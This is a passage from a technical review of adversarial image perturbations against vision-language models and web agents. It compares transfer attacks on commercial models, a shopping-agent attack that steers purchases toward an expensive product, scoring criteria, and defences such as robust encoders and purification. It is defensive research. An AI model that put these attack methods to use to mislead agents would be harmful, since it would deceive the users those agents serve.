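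| 256 and 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 and 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 and 512 | 55% | 38% |

The attack worked less often in every case when the page also included accurate text, which gave the model a second source of information. It worked better when the image filled more of the page, so an agent that uses a small phone screen may be easier to mislead than one that uses a full web page.

A second model that checks the agent's work helps only if the attack doesn't mislead it too. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator that could reject the agent's first attempt and ask for another. The evaluator reduced the captioner attack's success rate from 31% to 25% when it was given an accurate caption, but raised it to 36% when it was given the same misleading caption as the agent. In the second case, it approved more of the wrong actions and rejected some of the right ones.

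Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, studied a seller who wants an agent to prefer one item among several that all meet the user's request. Images they optimised on public CLIP encoders changed what GPT-4o perceived in 65.8% of cases. To influence choices, they moved the embedding of a product's picture towards that of a general phrase of praise, which worked better than moving it towards a description of the product. Their full attack also rewrote the product's text, so its results don't isolate the image's effect on the agents' choices.

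*ADVEDM* (2025) presents an attack designed to target robots and other agents that act in the physical world. It reports that the success rates of the attack's two versions fell by about 20% and 30% when the target changed from grey-box models to commercial VLMs. This test used 100 ordinary photographs and involved no physical actions, so it is evidence about perception only.

*MIP against Agent* (2025) describes patches of a screen altered to make computer-use agents carry out harmful actions. The attack optimises for the action directly, and it works even when the user's request and the screen layout change. Working across requests and layouts is different from transferring to a model the attacker has never used.

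### A shopping agent told to buy the cheapest item

The shopping attack by Qian and Kang, described earlier, combines both approaches. One part of its objective moves the expensive product's embedding towards those of cheap-looking goods, and the other makes the model output a click on that product. The table shows how often an agent chose the expensive product in 200 simulated scenarios when the attacker had the agent's weights.

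| Objective | Expensive product chosen |
|---|---|
| No attack | 4% |
| Embedding only | 39% |
| Click only | 45% |
| Both | 82% |

Changing the product's apparent character was therefore enough to reverse the choice in more than a third of cases, even though the screenshot showed the price. About half of the full attack's success comes from directly optimising the click, so the 82% doesn't measure misperception alone.

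The full attack also transferred to three commercial models from 2024. It succeeded in 35% to 41% of scenarios when Qian and Kang optimised against two VLMs, and in 9% to 13% when they optimised against one. Without an attack, the models chose the expensive product 2% of the time. The test was simpler than real shopping, because each model saw one screenshot and had to give the position of a single click. The attacker also needed to know the page layout in advance, and a seller uploading a product photograph might not know it.

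Qian and Kang read the agents' explanations for their wrong choices. In 45% of the successful attacks they examined, the agent acknowledged the high price but justified the purchase anyway, for example by calling the product better value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it mistook a neighbouring product's price for the item's. A model's explanation may not reveal what caused its choice, but the first group suggests that reading the price correctly didn't always protect the agent.

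In a smaller test, the attack's success rate depended on how the user phrased the request. It was about 68% with a strict price limit, 91% when the user asked for something budget-friendly and 95% when the user wanted the best deal quickly. Vague requests let appearance affect the choice more, but they also make it less clear that choosing the expensive product is a mistake.

Access to the page's underlying text helped more. The attack's success rate fell from 82% to 52% when agents received that text along with the screenshot, and to 13% when they received only the text. Agents that never see the image can't be affected by changes to its pixels, so the 13% must have some other cause.

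## How success is counted, and results on current commercial models

Successes against a shopping agent are easy to count, because the agent either clicks on the expensive product or doesn't. A VLM's description of a photograph is harder to score, because it can be wrong without matching the attacker's target, or can match only the target's main subject. Researchers count success by different criteria, so a success rate of 60% in one paper may describe a stronger attack than 80% in another.

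### One answer, several scores

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog running on a beach, and the target is a picture of a cat sleeping on a sofa. The VLM answers, "A cat running along a beach." The answer has the target's animal but the original's action and setting.

An untargeted measure counts an attack as successful if the answer no longer fits the original photograph. To check this, Zhang, Bai and colleagues show a second VLM the unaltered photograph and ask whether the description could reasonably apply to it, even if the description is incomplete. If the description calls a dog a cat, the second VLM would probably answer no, and the attack would count as a success.

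A targeted measure compares the answer with the target. Wang, Ma and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues have the victim describe both the altered image and the target image, and a language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. If sᵢ is the score for image i, c is the cut-off and there are N images, the attack success rate is

ASR = (number of images with sᵢ > c) / N

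Both groups use a cut-off of 0.5 for their main results. Zhao, Li and colleagues use 0.3 for M-Attack-V2. If the judge gives the cat on the beach a score of 0.4, the attack counts as a success at 0.3 but not at 0.5.

Keyword matching also measures how close the model's answer is to the target picture. People write a few keywords for each target picture, and a language model judges how many of them the answer matches. Zhao, Li and colleagues report the share of images whose answers match at least a quarter, at least half, and all of the keywords. If the keywords are "cat", "sleeping" and "sofa", an answer that matches only one of them passes only the first test.

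Other papers report how far a caption score falls instead of counting successes. For example, a paper might report that the CLIP similarity between the caption and the original photograph drops from 0.31 to 0.26.

| Measure | Result for "A cat running along a beach" |
|---|---|
| Untargeted, yes-or-no judge | Success |
| Targeted, cut-off 0.3 | Success |
| Targeted, cut-off 0.5 | Failure |
| At least a quarter of keywords | Success |
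| At least half of keywords | Failure |
| All keywords | Failure |
| Loss of caption score | 16% |

The differences are just as large in real results. Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded on 55.4% of images against LLaVA-1.5 by the yes-or-no test, but the average CLIP similarity of the captions fell by only 6%, from 0.315 to 0.297. Even a caption for a different picture would have some similarity to the photograph, so this score can't fall close to zero. CIDEr, which can, fell by about 94% when Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA's encoder. Huang and colleagues use "success rate" to mean the percentage drop in a score, which makes these measures even easier to confuse.

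The loosest keyword test also produces false successes. Attacks that the similarity judge rated as almost never successful on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still matched a quarter of the keywords for 12 to 17% of images, presumably because common words such as "man" fit many unrelated pictures. The same attacks scored zero under the strictest test, which requires every keyword to match.

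### How much the cut-off matters

Wang, Ma and colleagues scored the same answers at five cut-offs. Their own attack, PRAF-Attack, described earlier, starts with a coarse version of the target and also matches the encoders' intermediate layers. They used 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255.

| Victim and attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, M-Attack | 68.1% | 47.8% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 6.4% |
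| GPT-4o, M-Attack-V2 | 83.9% | 69.5% | 59.3% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o, PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4, M-Attack | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4, M-Attack-V2 | 36.9% | 19.7% | 13.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |

On GPT-4o, raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers M-Attack's success rate from 22.4% to 6.4% for the same images and answers. The judge's instructions help explain the drop. Under them, descriptions with the same subject and highly related content score 0.8 to 0.9, and only descriptions that are "nearly identical in meaning" score 1.0. Two accurate captions of the same photograph might not score above 0.9, especially since Wang, Ma and colleagues limited captions to 20 words. A low rate at 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that an attack failed to put its target into the answer.

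The instructions assign a score of 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but differ in content. A cut-off of 0.3 counts these as successes, so an answer can pass without mentioning the target's main subject.

The cut-off also affects how much better one attack looks than another. On GPT-4o, PRAF-Attack succeeds about 1.4 times as often as M-Attack at a cut-off of 0.5 and more than three times as often at 0.9. The average similarity, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.54 for M-Attack and 0.72 for PRAF-Attack.

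Success rates also depend on the choice of images. On Claude 3.7, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 67% of the time starting from ordinary photographs, 73% from aerial images and 83% from chest X-rays. PRAF-Attack performs poorly when the target contains dense text and the original has high-contrast textures, such as black and white patterns. An image set with more text in the targets would presumably give lower rates.

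### M-Attack-V2 on models from October 2026

The most recent results on commercial models come from the October 2026 version of the M-Attack-V2 paper. Zhao, Li and colleagues used 100 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a cut-off of 0.3. The first column of results in the table gives the range for three attacks that each applied the 2023 method of Zhao, Pang and colleagues to a single CLIP encoder. The second-to-last column shows M-Attack-V2 with DINOv2 and InternVL3 added to its four CLIP surrogates, and the last column shows the standard version on 1,000 pairs.

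| Victim | Single CLIP | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | With extra surrogates | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0–2% | 40% | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1–3% | 40% | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2–4% | 24% | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1–2% | 85% | 97% | 99% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 1–5% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1–2% | 88% | 95% | 99% | 88% |

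An attacker with only public encoders can therefore make current commercial models describe a chosen picture, often more than half the time. Fewer answers match the target closely. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of images according to the judge, but only 48% of the answers matched every keyword. On GPT-6 Astra, the two figures were 60% and 20%.

The single-encoder attacks and M-Attack-V2 differ in both method and number of surrogates. Yuan and colleagues separated the two effects by running newer attacks with only one CLIP encoder. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 dropped from 23.4% to 2%, and M-Attack-V2's dropped from 37.9% to 7%, so better methods evidently can't make up for having a single surrogate.

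The extra surrogates helped most on the two hardest targets. When Zhao, Li and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 the same five surrogates as MPCAttack, it succeeded on 74% of images against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 48% for MPCAttack. Wang, Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six open VLMs and found no such advantage. M-Attack-V2 with the extra surrogates was within about 4 percentage points of MPCAttack on all six and behind on four. The two comparisons used different target models, so both results may be right, but researchers also tend to know how to get the best out of their own method, and in each of these papers the new attack is the strongest overall.

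The budget makes a large difference on commercial models. The table shows M-Attack-V2's success rate in a separate test, which left out Claude.

| Victim | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% |

With a budget of 4/255, no attack in the test succeeded on more than 20% of images against the GPT-6 models, and M-Attack succeeded on 4 to 8%. In the shared-encoder setting, Mei and colleagues ruined LLaVA's captions with a budget of 2/255, but their attack was untargeted, which is easier.

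Grok 4.7 was much easier to attack than Gemini 3.8 Flash at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but at 16/255 the success rates on both were close to 100%. Tests at a large budget can therefore hide differences between victim models.

### FRA-Attack on fifteen victims

FRA-Attack, described earlier, weakens high frequencies in the gradient and matches fine variations across the target's patch tokens. Yuan and colleagues tested it with three CLIP surrogates, 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a cut-off of 0.5.

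| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FRA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 41.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 37.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 64.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |

The panel of 15 victims contains 12 different models, because three of the commercial ones were tested both with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rate by less than 3 percentage points on each of the three, which agrees with the earlier results for GPT-5. On the six open models, the success rate ranged from 28.0% for Gemma 3 to 87.1% for GLM-4.6V.

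FRA-Attack's lead over M-Attack-V2 comes partly from how the comparison was set up. Yuan and colleagues turned off M-Attack-V2's search for additional images similar to the target because they thought each attack should receive only one target image. FRA-Attack led by only 1.5 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Gemini 3 Flash, it did slightly better without its gradient filter (53.1%) than with it.

The results for Gemma 3 show why even a targeted success rate needs a baseline. Four older attacks succeeded on 9 to 16% of images against Gemma, but on only 0 to 2% against each of the other models without extended reasoning. The average similarity between Gemma's answers and the target descriptions was 0.22 to 0.27, compared with less than 0.08 for the others. Either these weak attacks happen to work on Gemma or, more likely, its descriptions of unrelated pictures are so alike that the judge mistakes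 some of them for matches. Scoring Gemma's answers about unaltered photographs against the same targets would show which explanation is right.

Comparing separate papers is more reliable when they follow the same protocol. The FRA-Attack and PRAF-Attack papers both used 1,000 pairs, targets from COCO, and the same budget and cut-off. On GPT-5.4, they reported success rates of 23.4% and 23.0%, respectively, for M-Attack, and 37.9% and 36.9% for M-Attack-V2. PRAF-Attack's own 60.8% on this model is well above FRA-Attack's 44.5%, but PRAF-Attack used two additional non-CLIP surrogates.

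### From one generation to the next

The PRAF-Attack paper tests the same images on an older and a newer model from each of three companies, which makes it a good check on whether newer models resist these attacks better.

| Change of model | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 | 68.1% to 23.0% | 92.5% to 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1 | 44.2% to 27.9% | 81.3% to 70.2% |
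| Claude 4.6 to Claude 4.7 | 44.2% to 52.7% | 69.2% to 76.5% |

The newer GPT and Gemini models were harder to attack, while the newer Claude was easier. Zhao, Li and colleagues found a similar split over a longer period. M-Attack-V2 succeeded almost every time against GPT-5 but on only 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate fell from 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 95% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

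The judge also changed over that period, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol. This change can't easily explain both the fall for GPT and the rise for Claude, because the first would need a stricter judge and the second a more lenient one. Much of the difference must therefore come from the models' own behaviour.

These results don't show what the companies changed. They might have switched to a vision encoder that is more similar or less similar to CLIP, resized or tiled images in a different way that disturbs the perturbation, or trained their models on adversarial images. A low success rate for one attack also doesn't mean that a model is generally robust. Against GPT-5.4, M-Attack failed on more than three-quarters of altered images, but PRAF-Attack succeeded on most with the same budget.

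Comparing results across papers can make changes look much larger than they are. M-Attack-V2 reached 100% on GPT-5 in one paper and 41.2% on GPT-5.2 in another. The first paper used 100 pairs and a cut-off of 0.3, while the second used 1,000 pairs, a cut-off of 0.5 and a reduced version of the attack. These figures therefore don't show how much harder GPT-5.2 is to fool.

### Untargeted attacks on commercial models

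Zhang, Bai and colleagues report higher success rates on GPT-5.4 than any of the targeted attacks. They strengthened every method in the comparison with three CLIP surrogates and random transformations of the image during optimisation. Their default budget is an average of 8/255 per pixel.

| Victim | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5% | 66.8% |
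| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 81.7% |

With a single surrogate and no random transformations, Grounding-Driven Attack reached a success rate of only about 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini, even with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks therefore also depend heavily on several surrogates.

The two GPT models were about equally vulnerable to untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks succeeded much less often on GPT-5.4. Perturbations may still disrupt GPT-5.4's interpretation of an image but less often steer it toward the content the attacker chose. This explanation is uncertain because the studies used different attacks and images, but a test that counted both outcomes on the same answers could settle it.

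An untargeted rate also includes mistakes that the model would have made without the attack. On CIFAR-10 photographs, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 2.2% to 32.0% under Grounding-Driven Attack, and Gemini 2.0's rose from 8.0% to 31.8%. On questions about text in images, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 19.4% to 43.0%, and Gemini 2.0's rose from 17.2% to 38.0%.

The paper defines success on these tasks as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, but its table must contain plain error rates, because it lists values above zero for unaltered images. GPT-4o originally answered 80.6% of the text questions correctly, and the attack raised its error rate from 19.4% to 43.0%. Under the paper's definition, the success rate is therefore between 29% and 53%. The lower figure (23.6/80.6) assumes the attack corrected none of GPT-4o's original mistakes, and the higher figure (43.0/80.6) assumes it corrected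 all of them.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays, divided evenly among four diagnoses, and GPT-4.1 misclassified 61% of them. They describe this as evidence of an "alarming" weakness, but they give no error rate for the original X-rays. Random guessing among four diagnoses would be wrong 75% of the time, and they say that two of the categories are hard to tell apart. The attack may have done serious damage, but we can't tell how much without the original error rate.

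### Errors by the judge

Using a language model instead of people makes it practical to score thousands of answers, but with some error. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had four models judge the same 100 attack examples. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 98% of them, while the two Gemini judges agreed on only 84%. All four judges agreed on 82 examples. If the two Gemini judges' disagreements all went in the same direction, switching between them would change the measured success rate by 16 percentage points.

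Agreement between judges doesn't establish accuracy, because they can share the same mistakes. The researchers don't claim to have compared the judges with people on a large scale. They sensibly chose a judge that was a different kind of model from the victim and never showed it the altered image, so the perturbation couldn't mislead it.

GPT-6.1 Sol judged the M-Attack-V2 results and was also one of the victim models. As judge, it received text rather than the altered images, but a model might still treat its own phrasing differently from another model's. The attack succeeded at almost the same rate against GPT-6.1 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, so there is no obvious sign of a large bias.

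People had written keywords for only 100 of the targets in the 1,000-image test, so Zhao, Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to write them for the other 900. On the 100 targets with both human and model keywords, the two sets gave the same result in 92% of cases at the quarter threshold, 87% at the half threshold and 93% when every keyword had to match.

### Whether people notice

Researchers often call these perturbations imperceptible, but they are not reliably so at a budget of 16/255. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed people 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 originals, in random order, and asked them to label each one.

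| Budget | Altered images labelled as altered | Originals labelled as original |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% |

The researchers emphasise that 58% of the altered images passed at the larger budget, even though people were looking for changes. But people flagged the other 42% and wrongly flagged only 2% of the originals, so many of the changes were plainly visible to someone looking for them. With equal numbers of altered and original images, about 95% of the flagged images would be altered, or 42/(42 + 2). At 8/255, the same calculation gives 80%.

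Someone glancing at a product listing would probably notice less, since they have no reason to look for a perturbation. Being able to compare the image with the original would probably make the changes easier to notice.

A second study compared the visibility of four attacks at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick those 20. People picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. Because each person had to pick half the images, these figures had to average 50%. They therefore rank the attacks by visibility but don't show that about 70% of M-Attack's images would go unnoticed.

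Attackers face a trade-off between success rate and detection by people. In the budget test, reducing the perturbation limit from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 44%, while the share of altered images that people identified fell from 42% to 27.4%.

### Small samples and repeated runs

The success rate p measured on N images has a standard error of approximately

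√( p(1 − p) / N )

A measured success rate of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points with 100 images and 1.5 points with 1,000. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, so 60% on 100 images is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured a 69% success rate for PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 with 100 randomly chosen pairs and 60.8% with the full 1,000.

Results for M-Attack-V2 vary between tests even when the settings appear to be the same. The paper reports results for the complete attack at 16/255 in its main comparison, its budget test and a test of different step sizes.

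| Victim | Main comparison | Budget test | Step-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 58% | 72% |

The choice of images alone can't explain the 18-point range for GPT-6 Luna. The researchers queried the services with default sampling, so the same image can produce different answers on different calls, and the attack also uses random crops. The 61% rate measured on 1,000 pairs is probably the best estimate.

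Removing the averaging over crops lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 44%, but two results for the complete attack differ by more than that. The averaging probably does help, since removing it also lowered the rate on GPT-6 Astra from 68% to 57%, though how much it helps is much less certain.

Companies can also update a model behind an API, and Zhao, Li and colleagues warn that their success rates may change as a result. A reported name can also fit more than one model. Wang, Ma and colleagues list one victim as Claude 4.6 and report 44.2% for M-Attack. Yuan and colleagues tested two models with that version number and found 49.2% for Opus and 42.1% for Sonnet, so anyone trying to repeat the 44.2% result would have to find out which model Wang, Ma and colleagues used.

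## Defences and what they cost

In an encoder-based attack, the attacker first finds a perturbation using a public copy of the encoder, or something close to it. The altered image then has to reach the encoder more or less intact, move the embedding, and change the downstream model's answer. Each of the main defences blocks one of these steps.

| Defence | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
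| Adversarially trained encoder | A small perturbation moving the embedding far | Lower accuracy on ordinary images |
| Cleaning the image | The perturbation reaching the encoder intact | Lost detail, extra computation |
| Secret or fine-tuned encoder | The attacker computing the victim's embedding and gradient | Training an encoder, or refitting the downstream model |
| Several encoders | One wrong embedding deciding the answer | Extra computation |
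| Detection | The downstream model acting on the wrong embedding | False alarms |

A defence can look strong simply because the attacker didn't know about it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it.

### Training the encoder to resist perturbations

Adversarial training, which *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes as the de facto standard, alternates between attack and repair. PGD alters each training image to do as much damage as the budget allows, and a training step then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the damage. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) credits a 2023 method called TeCoA with being the first to do this for CLIP. TeCoA uses labelled ImageNet photographs. For an altered image z whose correct class is y, its loss is

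−log( exp(cos(f(z), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(z), tₖ)) )

where f is the image encoder and tₖ is the text embedding of "A photo of a" followed by the name of class k. PGD looks for the z within the budget that makes this loss largest, and training makes it smaller.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with TeCoA. It protects an image's position relative to ImageNet's thousand class names, so it can distort embeddings of anything else. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, although a VLM's projector receives the embedding at its full length. Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. If f₀ is the original CLIP encoder and x the clean image, the loss is

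max over z of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

with z again within the budget. The clean image is one of the permitted values of z, so a small loss means that the new encoder gives clean images nearly the same embeddings as the old one. A developer can therefore put it into a finished VLM without retraining anything else.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that an encoder whose embeddings stay close to the originals preserves CLIP's similarities to text:

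| cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t) | ≤ min( 2/‖f₀(x)‖, 2/‖f(x)‖ ) · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖

If both embeddings have length 10 and are 0.5 apart, no text's similarity to the image can change by more than 0.1.

FARE needed only two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows how much accuracy both methods lost and what they gained when trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. The VLM is LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the last row, the attacker had all of the VLM's weights, including the robust encoder's, so the test was adaptive.

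| Test | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Questions about text in images | 37.1 | 20.7 | 27.6 |
| Questions about which objects are present | 84.5 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
| Classification without a VLM, 13 datasets | 73.1 | 54.2 | 61.1 |
| COCO captions under attack at 4/255 | 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.9 |

The losses were uneven. FARE's accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was 18.3%, compared with 62.6% for CLIP. Training with a budget of 2/255 instead of 4/255 raised the clean caption score from 102.4 to 109.9 but lowered the score under attack from 40.9 to 31.0.

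FARE did better against attacks that tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 photographs each, with 10,000 optimisation steps and a budget of 4/255. The attack always worked with CLIP and never with FARE. No successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, so their conclusion that such attacks are no longer possible is too strong. An attacker who only wants a wrong caption has an easier task, as the score of 40.9 shows.

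### Robust encoders as surrogates

Mei and colleagues made adversarial images using one version of CLIP and tested how well they worked on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a different version. They used their encoder-only attack with a budget of 8/255, twice that used to train the robust encoders. The table shows CIDEr scores on COCO.

| Images made on | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
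| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

FARE almost completely blocked adversarial images made using ordinary CLIP, scoring 100.4 on them and 102.4 on clean images. Its score fell to 48.6 on adversarial images made using FARE itself. Switching to FARE therefore protects a developer well against attackers who still use ordinary CLIP, but FARE's weights are also public, so attackers can use them instead.

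The danger is greater than the 48.6 figure suggests, because images made on TeCoA brought LLaVA with FARE down to 25.1. The attack on FARE evidently missed stronger perturbations within its budget. Part of FARE's weakness may come from its training objective, which Mei and colleagues describe as protecting the class token. Mei and colleagues attacked the patch tokens, which LLaVA's language model receives.

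Adversarial images made on the robust encoders also worked better on VLMs with other kinds of encoder. For these tests, Mei and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 16/255.

| Images made on | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images made using CLIP lowered the scores of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL by only about 5%. Images made using FARE lowered their scores by 33% and 27%, respectively, and MiniGPT-4's by 91%.

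The distinction between robust and fragile features offers an explanation. An attack on ordinary CLIP can succeed by changing fragile features that other encoders may not use. Adversarial training makes the encoder respond less to those features, so an attack has to change robust features, which other encoders are more likely to share.

In the earlier example of averaging surrogates, if adversarial training cut the peculiar part of the surrogate's gradient from a squared length of 9 to 1, the same as the shared part, the cosine with the victim's gradient would rise from 0.1 to 1/√(2 × 10), or about 0.22. Averaging ten ordinary surrogates gave 0.23, so one robust surrogate would align with the victim's gradient about as well as the average of ten ordinary ones.

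Mei and colleagues support a similar explanation by measuring how far adversarial images moved patch tokens. Images made on FARE moved ordinary CLIP's tokens further than images made on CLIP did, while images made on CLIP barely moved FARE's tokens. But the images made on FARE did less damage to LLaVA with CLIP, which scored 38.7 on them and 3.7 on the images made on CLIP, so the distance the tokens moved can't be the whole explanation.

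Releasing a robust encoder gives some protection to the developers who adopt it, but it also gives attackers a better surrogate to use against everyone else. Mei and colleagues say that defending against images made on robust encoders is an unsolved problem. The three non-CLIP models they attacked are older open models, so the size of the effect on current commercial models is uncertain.

### Robust encoders of 2025 and 2026

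FARE stays close to CLIP so that developers can use it in existing VLMs, but this also limits how robust it can become. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) gave up that compatibility. They took a large encoder that other researchers had trained adversarially on web-scale data, and trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with it. In the table, the attacker had all the weights. The last column shows accuracy on questions about text in clean images.

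| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | Text questions, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1 |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4 |
| Large robust encoder | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3 |

The large encoder's caption score under attack was more than double FARE's, but its score on clean images fell by a further 7 points. The drop was much larger for reading text, where its accuracy on clean images was little more than half that of ordinary CLIP. This might rule the encoder out for an agent that has to read screenshots or product labels.

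Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, developed a way to predict which robust encoders will work well in a VLM that takes little compute. They train a single matrix to map the robust encoder's embeddings onto CLIP's, then test whether the mapped embeddings can classify images under attack using CLIP's text embeddings. Encoders trained adversarially on large collections of images and text did well, while those trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse. VLMs built on the better encoders scored an average of 28 CIDEr points higher under strong attacks than VLMs with drop-in replacements such as FARE, and 11.7% higher on question answering.

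Adversarially training the rest of the VLM made LLaVA worse on both clean and altered images when the encoder was ordinary CLIP. With a robust encoder, it added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% on question answering. The training probably fails with ordinary CLIP because the projector and language model can't learn to recover the right answer from an embedding that no longer contains it.

Other recent work still uses the approach that needs less compute. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and uses it in LLaVA for every task. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* trains with richer text descriptions than TeCoA's.

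Resistance to adversarial perturbations doesn't imply resistance to other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested VLMs on natural variations in images and found that adversarially robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

### Compressing or purifying the image

Images can be cleaned before encoding without changing the encoder. JPEG compression converts blocks of pixels into frequencies and rounds the results, which removes many faint, fine patterns. Zhang, Jha and colleagues placed it before ImageBind and AudioCLIP and attacked both with a perturbation budget of 16/255. JPEG cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and to 27% on AudioCLIP.

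They then ran an adaptive test. JPEG's rounding step gives PGD no useful gradient, because a small change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. So they replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation while optimising the image. The new images succeeded 88% of the time on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP with real JPEG compression in place.

JPEG still reduced the similarity between altered images and their target texts on ImageBind, from 0.77 without JPEG to 0.40 for the adaptive images with it. A similarity of 0.40 is easily enough to fool a nearest-label classifier, but image generators need a closer match, so JPEG might offer them some protection.

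Zhao, Li and colleagues tested JPEG and a stronger method, diffusion purification, on images made by M-Attack-V2. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise with an image generator, which also removes some of the perturbation. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the original image.

| Cleaning method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
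|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression almost stopped the attack on ImageBind, but it had little effect on M-Attack-V2 at the same perturbation budget. M-Attack-V2 optimises over random crops, which probably makes its perturbations less dependent on fine detail. Heavy purification worked well, but Zhao, Li and colleagues say it comes close to generating a new image. They don't report how accurately the models described clean images after heavy purification, so its effect on ordinary users is unknown. The attack images weren't optimised to survive either cleaning method, so an adaptive attacker could presumably do better.

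*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) combines purification with voting. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it with some randomness, makes ten rebuilt versions of the input. The defence runs each version through the encoder and downstream model and takes the most common answer.

The defence was tested on ImageBind and the image generator from the earlier experiments. Without it, 62% of the pictures generated from altered photographs matched the attacker's label, and none matched the original label. With it, none matched the attacker's label and 43% matched the original, about the same as the 42% for clean photographs without a defence.

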